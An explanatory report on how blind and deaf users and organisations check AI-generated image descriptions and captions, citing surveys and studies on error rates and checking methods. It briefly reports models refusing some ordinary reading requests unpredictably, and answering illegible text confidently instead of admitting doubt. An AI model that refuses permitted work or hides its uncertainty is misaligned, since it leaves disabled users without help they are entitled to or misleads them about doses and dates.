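# Human oversight and verification of AI used for accessibility and user experience

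## What do AI accessibility tools produce, and who can check it?

Accessibility is the practice of making information, products and services usable for people with disabilities. Much digital accessibility work converts information from one form to another, such as pictures into words, speech into text, or typed text into a voice. For decades, people did most of this work themselves. Sighted friends read mail aloud, stenographers captioned lectures, and consultants tested websites page by page. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and some of their mistakes are very hard to notice.

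Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct, stop or overrule an AI system. Verification is the narrower task of finding out whether a particular AI output is correct. Both matter because many of the newer tools run on multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text and answer in language. These models sometimes hallucinate, presenting as fact something their input does not support.

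### Tools for disabled people and tools for organisations

Disabled people use some of these tools directly. Blind and low-vision (BLV) users, who cannot see well enough to check an image by eye, photograph a label or a room and get a description back. They usually hear it through a screen reader, which turns the content of a screen into speech or braille. Deaf and hard-of-hearing (D/HH) users, who cannot hear well enough to check a caption by ear, read captions from automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text without a human captioner. People who cannot rely on their own speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices and apps, which speak for them. Some of these now use AI to predict the next words or generate the voice. The newest of these tools is the UI agent, an AI system that operates a website or program for its user by clicking and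 typing.

Organisations use another set of tools to make or test their own products. A publisher can have software draft alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. A web team can run a scanner that checks for violations of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the usual standard for web accessibility, and have a language model rewrite the faulty code. Some companies instead install an overlay, a script marketed as a way to make a site accessible without changing its underlying code. Designers have also begun to test products on simulated users, AI models that play the part of disabled people.

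The division matters because an employee who asks for alt text can normally see the picture and check the text against it, while a blind reader can't. The two sets of tools overlap, since the same models power both and disabled people often use their own apps to fill gaps an organisation left, for instance by photographing a form that a screen reader can't read. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit, recommends that organisations use AI, where appropriate, to make documents accessible as they produce them, rather than leave the job to the end user.

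### Why the user often cannot check

Suppose a blind woman photographs a letter from her bank, and an app reads out the payment due date as the 16th when the printed date is the 10th. To catch the mistake, she would have to read the date herself, but she used the app because she could not.

Deaf people face the same problem with sound. For example, a deaf man might follow a phone call with his pharmacist through automatic captions, and the software might write "fifteen milligrams" when the pharmacist said "fifty". The caption would still make sense, and he couldn't check it against the audio himself.

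*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling tools for blind makers, calls this a verification asymmetry and adds that the means of checking can be inaccessible too. Developers often explain a vision model's answer with a heatmap, which colours the regions of the picture that most influenced the result. Someone who can't see the picture can't use the heatmap to check the answer.

Knowing the subject helps users catch some AI errors. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision (BLV) people in the United States, all screen reader users with experience of generative AI. One participant knew enough about the subject to catch an error in a measurement task, although the system had given no sign of doubt. The researchers conclude that these tools deserve the least trust when users have nothing else to check them against, which is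 often why they turned to the tool. They also compare the AI with the relative who used to read the label. A relative can hesitate or look again on request, while an AI model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

Most of the interviewees kept financial, medical and navigation questions for a human and used the AI for smaller tasks. This policy is sensible, but Dey and colleagues point out that it assumes users can tell beforehand which requests will turn out to be serious.

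Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It doesn't explain the cases above, because people like the woman with the bank letter have no other evidence. An editor who approves a wrong description of a photograph she can see does have that evidence, so her error calls for a different remedy. Someone who speaks through an AAC device knows what she meant, so she can judge the words as long as she sees or hears them before her listener does. A blind person who sends a UI agent to buy a train ticket needs to find out both what the page offered and what the agent did there.

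### The people who can check

The user is often the only person available to check an AI tool's output. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind and low-vision people check image descriptions by using their other senses, retaking the photo from a new angle, or running one picture through several apps and looking for contradictions. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues report similar methods from 26 blind people, who also tested their apps on familiar objects when little was at stake. These methods are good at exposing inconsistency, but they don't show which of two conflicting answers is right, and two apps built on similar models may agree on the same error.

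A remote human helper can check an AI tool's output because the helper can see or hear the original. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the help page for an app that describes photos, explains how a user can move from the AI chat to a call with a sighted volunteer, a step known as a handover. The company Aira employs professional visual interpreters instead of volunteers. Its *Introducing Project Astra* describes a trial of a Google prototype in which an interpreter monitors every AI call and can step in. In US telephone relay services, the equivalent helper is the communications assistant, who captions or relays calls and whom the federal rules in the eCFR define as a person.

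Alharbi and colleagues cite earlier research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing (D/HH) users of sound recognition software also checked its alerts with hearing people they trusted. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a study of people who correct automatic captions, D/HH participants wanted human correction to be permanent: "A human being should still stand between AI and us."

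Professional editors and auditors work on the organisation's side. They can usually see and hear the original, and they know the standards, so in theory they are the best placed to check AI output. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 on an industry survey in which 90% of organisations backed up automated accessibility results with some form of manual testing and 10% relied on AI tools alone. These figures do not show how thorough the manual testing was. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) found that staff who drafted descriptions with AI did not engage with it enough to oversee it meaningfully.

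*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) presents an AI agent that tests web pages against individual WCAG requirements and records its evidence. These records might help auditors make better decisions, but the evaluation covers only the agent's predictions. The paper treats the effect on auditors as a separate question, which remains open.

Disabled testers can show how a product behaves when someone using a screen reader tries to complete a task, which a sighted auditor can miss. An early case is the pilot of Be My AI, which then ran on the model GPT-4V. OpenAI reported in 2023 that nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers used the app from March to early August of that year, that the group had grown to 16,000 by September, and that the testers found hallucinations and other errors. Blind testers are still subject to the verification asymmetry. They can find contradictions and absurdities,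 but adding more testers may not help catch a description that is wrong but plausible.

Regulators are the furthest removed from individual outputs. In 2026 the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, granted ClearCaptions full certification to caption calls using both communications assistants and automatic speech recognition (ASR). Certification determines who may offer the service, but it does not check or correct individual captions during a call.

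These checkers can't simply replace one another. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) give each a separate job in a system that writes medication instructions for patients with cognitive disabilities or low vision. Domain experts confirm that the content is correct and safe. Accessibility specialists check the instructions against the standards. End users report whether they understand the instructions, which meeting a standard can't guarantee. The system's owners adjust the rules based on what the others find.

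### Before release, during use, after an error

A check before release can be a checkpoint, a fixed point where work stops until a person has checked or chosen something. In Jerry and colleagues' design, software compares the generated instructions with the structured medication data and measures how readable they are. If it detects a contradiction in the dose or a missing safety warning, it holds the text until a human reviewer approves it. The researchers have built the pipeline but have not yet tested it with users.

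Checkpoints suit leaflets, web pages and textbook figures because people can review them before they are published. Nobody can review a live caption or a description of a photo a blind person has just taken in advance, because the tool produces it when the user needs it. Testing before release can show how often such a tool makes mistakes, but not whether the particular answer a user is about to act on is correct.

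That leaves checks during use, by the user or through a handover, which take time when the user wants an answer. If somebody notices an error afterwards, people can correct the record, complain, or retrain the model.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between three kinds of oversight for high-risk AI in general. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides single outputs. Systemic oversight uses accumulated data, often from days or weeks, to redesign or retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper also defines human oversight more strictly than the definition above. An organisation must designate and train people for the role, and they must have the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. A blind person alone with a phone doesn't meet this definition. If a provider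 tells her to verify important answers herself, it makes her responsible for checking them without giving her the means to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn against this because it creates an illusion of human control.

### How often errors hurt people: the AFB survey

The AFB's *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few figures that compare disabled and nondisabled users of the same kinds of tool. It surveyed 1,735 US adults between 1 July and 15 October 2025, of whom 1,070 reported a disability or health condition and 665 did not. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the questions. Participants could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

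Everyone in the sample used AI at least occasionally, so the results don't describe disabled Americans in general, and the sample would exclude people who had given up AI after a bad experience. About 84% had a job and roughly 72% held at least a bachelor's degree. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and older automatic captions. While 92% of participants had learned to use AI by playing with it on their own, only 9% had learned through training at work, whereas Gaube and colleagues have a trained overseer in mind.

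The researchers asked participants whether an AI tool had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their lives harder. The first report, in March 2026, gave raw counts of those who said yes. The follow-up report in August, *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), removed people whose later answers showed that they did not really use the tool in question, which probably explains its slightly lower counts. The comparison below uses the August counts and percentages calculated from them.

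| Group | Users | Hurt by an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLV users of AI descriptions | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Sighted disabled users of AI descriptions | 168 | 14 | 8% |
| Nondisabled users of AI descriptions | 164 | 15 | 9% |
| D/HH users of AI captions | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Hearing disabled users of AI captions | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Nondisabled users of AI captions | 315 | 14 | 4% |

Two of these percentages differ from those printed in Hanuschock and Silverman. They give 15% for 57 of 473 hearing caption users with disabilities, which is 12%, and 9% for 14 of 168 sighted description users with disabilities, which is 8%. The ranking of the groups in captioning is the same with either set of figures.

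The D/HH group has only 54 people, so one person more or fewer would move its rate by almost two percentage points. A conventional 95% interval around 13 of 54 runs from about 15% to 37%. Even the low end is well above the nondisabled rate, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant recognised the error because topical medication is not chewed, but would have had no such clue if the tool had given the wrong number of daily applications. Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on its app for medicines or dosages. Another participant used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and reported that it gave wrong information that would have caused serious filing mistakes if a human had not checked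 it. One caption user saw the wrong date for a naturalisation ceremony, and another saw captions that attributed a racial slur to a colleague who had not used it.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the rates differ so much because BLV and D/HH users cannot confirm the output against the original and may use the tools in higher-stakes situations. More frequent use must also explain some of the gap. Among people who used description tools, 51% of BLV users and 9% of sighted users did so at least once a day. For captions, the daily shares were 54% of D/HH users and 20% of hearing users. Daily users have many more chances to encounter a harmful error, so the survey can't show that any single description is more dangerous for a blind person than for a sighted one. The rates also don't describe any particular model, because the question covered whatever tools people had used up to autumn 2025.

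Relying on self-report probably distorts the numbers in the other direction, because people can only report errors they noticed. Disabled users of descriptions were more likely than nondisabled users to call them "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but disabled users of captions were less likely to do so (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues found the same pattern in their March analysis and take it to mean that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. That seems plausible, since a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, whereas a wrong description can still be fluent. A blind person who pays a bill late because an app misread the date may blame the bank or her own memory, and then she is not among the 61. To find out how many errors go unnoticed, researchers have to compare the descriptions with the pictures.

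## Can blind users tell when an AI description is wrong?

Blind users catch some errors in AI descriptions, mostly those that contradict something they already know or can feel. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) checked an app's answers against the photos that 20 blind and low-vision people took over two weeks of everyday use.

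The participants used VisionPal, an app the researchers built to work like Microsoft's Seeing AI, because outsiders can't collect usage data from commercial apps. VisionPal ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, and their diaries date from October to December 2024. They took a photo, got a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about the picture. Afterwards, they answered a short survey about how satisfied they were with the information and how much they trusted it. As a precaution, the researchers asked them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. The diaries contain 551 entries, and participants asked a total of 626 follow-up questions in 375 of them.

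### Good descriptions, unreliable answers

The researchers gave a first description 3 points if it contained no hallucinations, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. The average score was 2.9, and 92% of the descriptions scored 3.

Answers to the follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers excluded 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo, for instance because it was too blurry, and graded GPT-4o's responses to the other 549.

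| Outcome | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Contained something false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Refused to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

The 22.2% understates the risk to someone who has just heard an answer, because it is calculated from a total that includes refusals and failures. GPT-4o answered 468 questions, and 26% of those answers contained something false. For text and graphics, 54 of 118 answers (46%) did.

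Questions about text were also the most common kind. Participants wanted the app to read recipes, medicine labels and letters, and it got cooking times, temperatures, portions and doses wrong. It did better on colours and other visual features, where 77% of answers were fully correct. The figure for identifying objects was 58%.

Descriptions were more accurate than answers partly because the two had different tasks. A one-sentence overview has few chances to be wrong because it leaves out most details, and the scoring ignored omissions. People asked questions when they wanted a detail, often in small print. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training also contributes, because it rewards answers that people like over admissions of doubt, but a diary study can't test that explanation. A good first description is therefore weak evidence that the app will read the dose correctly.

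A user can't assume that the model was able to read a label just because it didn't refuse. In the diaries, GPT-4o tended to answer confidently even when the text was illegible. Most of its refusals to read text had to do with privacy. It declined to read one participant's envelope but read out another's letter in full, including details of his salary.

### Why a wrong dose is hard to notice

Participants still rated the information at 3.76 out of 5 for trust, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 "trustworthy". They gave a 1 or a 2 in only 26 of the 446 completed surveys. Those low scores typically came from people who discovered the error immediately, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app replied that there was none, and nothing in its answer gave the participant a reason to doubt it, but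 a friend standing nearby saw the mould.

The ratings cover a whole diary entry, so they don't show how far people trusted each answer, but they do suggest what people were reacting to. Participants gave low scores for trust or satisfaction more often when they wanted something read than when they had other goals. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute this to the app refusing requests unpredictably and switching between reading text in full and summarizing it. A blind person can notice both of those faults by listening, but can't hear that a digit is wrong. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as accurate answers built up her trust. That was reasonable, but her record of the app's accuracy could only include the errors she had noticed.

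People notice an error when it conflicts with something else they know, so blind users can easily reject an absurd description. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision screen reader users in the United States in March 2025. Respondents had heard apps describe green beans as spark plugs and a pair of boots as food. Another respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. That error is harder to notice because both are fruit in cans of the same shape.

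Errors in numbers are even harder to notice, because numbers contain much less redundancy than language. A misread letter usually produces a word that doesn't fit. One participant in the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues regularly heard an app read web addresses as ending in "dot corn", and corrected it to "dot com" without thinking. But a misread digit still produces a plausible number. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of a 100 mg dose and a 200 mg dose, and a wrong house number is also hard to spot, since the street probably has a house with that number too. Dates can go wrong even when the app reads every character correctly. For one of Alharbi's participants, Seeing AI turned "10/01" on a work document into 1 October, when the deadline was 10 January.

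The user may then learn of the error only from its consequences. One of Garg's respondents became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy to check.

### Blurred, rotated and badly framed photos

The diary participants photographed whatever they needed to know about, so the study can't separate the effect of a hard question from that of a bad photo. Garg and colleagues isolated the photo's effect by testing four models on 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind people. Of these, 729 had no visible fault, and 1,130 were blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed. The researchers kept only photos in which sighted people could identify the product.

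All four models received the same instructions. Four researchers then graded every caption by hand without knowing which model had produced it. To count as correct, a caption had to name the product, the brand and the variety, so "beans" was not enough for a can of Great Value light red kidney beans. The percentages below are the share of products each model identified correctly.

| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
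|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
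| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All faulty photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The last row also includes 87 photos with other faults, such as poor lighting or an obstruction. Some groups are small, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. But the drop from clean to faulty photos is large for every model.

The models also differed in which image fault harmed their performance most. In a regression that allowed for overlapping faults, it was blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, bad framing for Gemini, and rotation for Molmo. A blind user who has learned to hold the phone in a way that suits one app may need to hold it differently for another.

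Some failed captions only left out a detail, so these figures don't mean that GPT-4.1 hallucinated in a quarter of the faulty photos. Llama, for example, recognised a box of Lemonhead candy but missed "& Friends" and "chewy". Other captions named the wrong product. Gemini described the kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, and Molmo described them as turkey chilli. A user holding the can would have no easy way to rule out either. The strict grading also explains why GPT-4.1 scored lower here than GPT-4o did on first descriptions in the diary study, which didn't penalise omissions.

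The test doesn't provide an error rate for daily life either. Garg and colleagues chose photos to represent clean and faulty cases, and the mix doesn't reflect how often blind people take each kind. They also could not reliably grade expiry dates or ingredient lists, which many users want. In their survey, people complained that apps could not read all the instructions on round bottles such as eye drops. Round labels alone made little difference in the test, but the models only had to name the product, which is much easier than reading directions that wrap around a bottle.

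### What newer models may have changed

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error rate on questions about text and the accuracy on faulty photos are the figures most likely to be out of date. The product test used the same photos for all four models, and GPT-4.1 got twice as many of the faulty ones right as Molmo did, so much of the difficulty came from the models and could shrink as they improve. Descriptions have already improved once. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, a captioning model that predated large language models averaged about 2 out of 3 for accuracy, although the scale was defined differently. The pattern of refusals may also have changed, in either direction, because it depends on what each developer considers sensitive.

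A better model should make fewer mistakes of every kind, but a plausible error, such as a wrong dose, will be as hard to notice as before. Users may also check less as a tool improves. Trust rose between the two diary studies, from 2.43 on a four-point scale to the equivalent of 3.07. If users relax their checks faster than the error rate falls, they could act on more wrong answers than before. Testing this would require counting both the errors the model makes and the errors users catch.

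### How blind people check an answer

Alharbi and colleagues conducted their 26 interviews in September and October 2023. All the participants used Seeing AI and only seven used the GPT-4-based Be My AI, so the errors they described come largely from older software. But most of their ways of checking for errors don't depend on the model.

**Trying the tool on known objects.** Many participants learned what an app could do by using it where they already knew the answer and a mistake would do no harm. One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands of tequila that the bar did not sell. These tests are good at exposing recurring weaknesses, and they take little time after the start because users can apply what they learned to later answers. But they can't show whether the app has misread a particular unfamiliar label, and an app that does well with soup tins may still misread pill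 bottles. What users have learned also becomes less reliable whenever the developer changes the model behind the app.

Participants could check some descriptions using touch, sound and context. One could tell a can of beans from a can of corn by shaking it. Another rejected the answer "possibly ice pop" because the package felt like corn on the cob in supermarket cellophane. A third doubted that a shirt was light blue because the fabric felt like the lavender one. These checks take seconds, but they rely on having handled the object before, and they can't detect a difference that exists only in print. For example, two strengths of the same tablet may come in boxes that feel identical. Touch and smell also can't verify a description of a view across the street or a photo on a screen.

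Sometimes the quickest way to check an answer is to act on it. A participant who worked in a school asked Be My AI to read the extension number of their office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor. This was a reasonable check because a wrong call does no harm, but checking a medicine dose by taking it could be dangerous.

**Asking sighted people.** A sighted person can catch almost any error in a description of something in front of them, if asked. For important matters, Alharbi's participants planned ahead and asked trusted friends or relatives. For small things, they asked whoever was around, such as a paratransit driver who could confirm the colour of a shirt. One participant would look for sighted help if an answer seemed wrong and the matter was important, so a plausible error might never be checked.

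Asking a sighted person also takes time and means giving up some privacy. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of the respondents said that they "rarely" or less often checked an app's answer about a product with a sighted person, and 48 of 86 preferred to rely mainly on AI when personal privacy mattered most. One said, "If I ask a human, someone will know". On a separate question, 39 of the 86 said they would rely mainly on AI to read a medication label, although several apps warn against doing so. The 19 people interviewed by Dey and colleagues were more cautious and mostly kept medical questions for a human. The two groups may simply differ, but given the survey, it is unsafe to assume that users will take their most serious questions to a person.

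**Comparing apps and devices.** A few participants tried two tools on the same letter or room. When TapTapSee and Seeing AI described the same room, one mentioned a clock and the other a hat, which left the participant unsure what was there. Another participant wanted to check Be My AI's description of the buttons on a grill, but they were marked with symbols instead of words, which Seeing AI would not have read well. Comparing can also mean opening another app and photographing the object again.

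Agreement between apps is weaker evidence than it seems. In the product photo test, a badly framed picture showed a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero. Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified it as Pepsi Zero, and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero. A blind shopper who checked apps built on the first three models would have been more confident in the wrong answer. These models come from different developers, so choosing apps from different companies doesn't guarantee independent answers.

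A barcode is a better second source because it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the picture. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scans the barcode first and then checks whether the AI's description matches. A barcode can confirm that a can contains beans, but not when the beans expire. Scanning can also be slow. One of Alharbi's participants spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, and Seeing AI then failed to recognise it.

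Another of Sakib's participants takes three or four photos from different angles and accepts an answer that keeps coming up. A small change in the photo can change the answer. In the product test, all four models failed on a blurred, rotated box of Mucinex with half of the letter M out of frame, and three of them got it right in a second photo that included the whole letter. Retaking the photo helps with errors like this, but not when the model makes the same mistake from every angle, and a user who hears "bottle" three times still doesn't know what the bottle contains.

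Users also ask the app to check its own description, which takes the least effort. One of Sakib's interviewees described asking whether a shirt was really red, and the app apologized and said it was maroon. One of Alharbi's interviewees asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane. The object was a cane, but the app still called it a hiking pole. A model can change a correct answer or repeat a wrong one, so neither response shows whether the original description was right. In the diary study, GPT-4o correctly answered only 68% of the questions that asked it to verify something.

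### How many errors users catch

Interviews show which methods people use but not how often the methods work. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured this directly. The researchers sent 15 grocery products and a phone to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. An app on the phone named each product from a photo, or said "Don't know" when its confidence was low. Participants picked up a product, photographed it, and judged whether the app had named it correctly. They repeated the whole task so the researchers could see whether practice helped.

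On average, participants identified only half of the errors. On the second attempt they decided faster, but the share of errors they found did not change significantly. They also felt less certain, mainly because the app gave inconsistent answers for similar objects. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in error detection.

Several features of the task should have made it easier than real life. The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, could handle every object, and had heard the list of 15 products beforehand. Four were legally blind but reported more than light perception, so some may have had useful sight. The products made the task harder, because they included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water, and jars of dill and oregano, which are easy to confuse by touch. A wrong answer was also likely to name another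 item on the list, so it would rarely sound absurd.

The app used an object recogniser that the researchers had trained for these products, so its error rate doesn't indicate how often GPT-4o or any other multimodal model would be wrong. The human result probably carries over better, because a person checking a can of cola uses the same senses and memories whichever model identified it. The figure of half comes from 12 people and 15 products, though, and would likely be higher for strange errors and lower for a misread number on a label.

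In interviews before the task, many participants said they preferred to look for errors on their own, using context, any remaining vision, repeated attempts or other apps, instead of asking a sighted person. Most worried about misrecognition, but some did not report difficulty identifying errors. During the task, participants missed half of the errors on average, so users may overestimate how well they check.

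### Blaming the photo

Users who notice an error may still misjudge its cause. Sakib and colleagues found that participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera angle or lighting and did not question the model. "It's garbage in, garbage out", one said. The researchers call this a self-blame bias. This is an early finding from six interviews, and the study did not measure how often the bias occurs. However, some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed in 2023 had the same doubts. One sometimes wondered whether an inaccuracy came from "my picture taking skills".

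Poor photos can make a model less accurate, but they don't justify a confident wrong answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy in the product test fell from 98.5% on clean photos to 74.9% on faulty ones, yet sighted people could identify the products in those faulty photos, so the information the model needed was still there. In the diary study, all 122 answers that contained something false were to questions the researchers had judged answerable from the photo. Even on clean product photos, GPT-4.1 failed 11 times out of 729 and Llama 101 times.

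Blind users have little chance of working out for themselves what is wrong with a photo. Only six of Garg's 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough. Most just tried again. Fifty-four said they usually took two or three photos, and 41 said it typically took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Some had a physical disability that made it hard to hold the camera steady, so they could not reliably follow advice to take a better photo.

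Self-blame also protects the tool's reputation. A user who thinks she caused an error has no reason to report it, and she might leave it out when answering a survey like the AFB's about whether an AI mistake ever hurt her. Self-blame weakens the easiest checking method too, which is trying an app on familiar objects. She learns where the model fails only if she attributes its mistakes to the model. If she blames the kitchen light each time, she can test the app for months and still trust it to read an unfamiliar label.

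## How can a description tool help its user check an answer or reach a person?

A description tool can give its user evidence about how reliable an answer is, or connect her to someone who can see the picture. Developers and researchers have tried several kinds of evidence, including the wording of the description.

### Cautious wording

In 2017, when automatic captions were much cruder than they are now, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues tested whether a caption's wording could make blind people more sceptical of it (*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*). They first watched six blind or nearly blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with captions generated by Microsoft software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that this could happen and explained that phrases such as "I'm not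 really sure but I think" showed how confident the algorithm was.

The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. When a caption didn't fit the tweet, they tended to invent a story that connected the two. One tweet from Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that America's best days were over. It included a photo of her walking onto a stage, but the software's caption described a man doing a skateboard trick and came with a disclaimer. One participant suggested the skateboarder might be an older man. She normally asked her daughter to check a photo before sharing it, but said she would probably have retweeted this one. Others laughed at the disclaimers, and one called the confidence levels the least useful information he had heard.

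The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Each respondent heard ten tweets with captions in one of four styles. Two styles stressed the chance that the caption was right, as in "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and two stressed the chance that it was wrong, as in "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong". In each pair, one style used percentages and the other used words such as "really confident".

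When captions clashed with the tweet, respondents who heard about the chance of error reported less trust in them (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and rated them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). Whether the caption used numbers or words made no significant difference, and overall trust in the captioning system was about the same in all four groups.

The wording helped only slightly, and it lowered trust only when the tweet gave respondents a reason to doubt the caption. A misread dose seldom comes with such a clue.

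Better wording can't correct a bad confidence score either. The software gave a 98% chance that one picture showed a horse standing in a green field, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course. The cautious version of that caption mentioned a 2% chance of error, which was just as misleading.

If a tool hedges only some of its claims, users will reasonably treat the others as safer, which can make errors in those claims more convincing. In the 2025 study *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, one blind participant trusted a description of a chart because it sounded factual and contained no "perhaps" or "there may be". The chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

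### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating is useful only if it matches accuracy, so that roughly nine in ten answers rated 90% are correct. MacLeod's respondents hardly used the ratings they had. Their average trust score was 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones.

Many of today's commercial multimodal models don't give developers a confidence score. A description can also be a paragraph long and mix true and false claims, and the user can't tell from one rating for the whole paragraph which sentence to doubt.

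The prototype in *Surfacing Variations* rates each claim separately. It collects nine descriptions of the same picture, three from each of three models, and counts how many support the claim. In one example, a coffee table has a top of marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%). The 56% means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, not that the top has a 56% chance of being marble. GPT described it as marble all three times and Claude described it as glass all three times, so a user who repeatedly asked just one of these models would have heard the same material each time.

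The 15 blind or low-vision participants differed in how they wanted to hear this information. Five preferred the names of the models behind each claim, because they could tell where the models disagreed and learn what each was good at. Four preferred percentages, which one of them said her screen reader handled better. Another four wanted no rating at all, because the description sounded more natural without one. Only two preferred verbal ratings such as "well-supported", which several others found ambiguous or confusing.

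These preferences are hard to reconcile in one default setting. A sighted reader can glance past a figure in brackets, but a screen reader user has to listen to it, and rating every claim adds to an already long description. The prototype lets users choose a format or turn the ratings off, which seems right for now.

### Layered descriptions

A layered description starts with a short summary and gives more detail on request. *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short* (Robinson, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study in which eleven blind people used Be My AI in daily life for ten days. The app began every conversation with a full description of the photo instead of a short summary, regardless of what the user wanted to know, even when one participant only wanted to find her keys. More than half of the participants called this a serious problem.

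The researchers analysed 418 interactions. Participants typically asked questions of 10 to 20 words, and the answers were more than ten times as long. Some conversations ran to 21 exchanges. Some participants adapted by telling the app why they were asking, and one said this helped to "narrow the lane dramatically".

Long answers also make errors harder to catch. They contain more claims that could be false, and a listener may have to listen to most of them before reaching the one she needs to check.

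Exploring a picture in layers may also make users more sceptical. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore a picture by touch at several levels of detail. They became more sceptical of AI errors than when they only read a caption, probably because a detail that contradicted the summary or another detail gave them a clue to a mistake. If the model repeats the same mistake in every layer, users won't get that clue.

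A short summary can also leave out something the user doesn't know to ask about. In the 3D modelling study in *Beyond Being Accurate*, ten BLV participants could form a general impression of an object from spoken descriptions, but they couldn't reliably specify changes to it, which required knowing about features they hadn't thought to ask about. A summary of a box of tablets might leave out a warning not to take them with alcohol. A layered tool should probably put safety warnings in the first layer, even if that makes the summary longer.

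### Showing where descriptions differ

Some blind users already compare answers from different apps themselves, and the *Surfacing Variations* prototype automates this. It sends the photo and question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then breaks the nine descriptions into individual claims, groups the ones about the same thing, and writes a merged description that keeps the alternatives, such as "marble or glass or wood". It also summarizes which claims the models share, which conflict, and which come from only one model.

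All 15 participants in the test had used AI descriptions before. The researchers chose nine difficult images, six of them from a collection of photos taken by blind people. Some were poor quality, some showed maps or charts that models often misread, and some came with questions of taste, such as whether an outfit matched.

Each participant heard a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, meaning a false claim, a claim nobody could verify from the image, or an opinion. Each column below therefore covers 45 attempts.

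| Result | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
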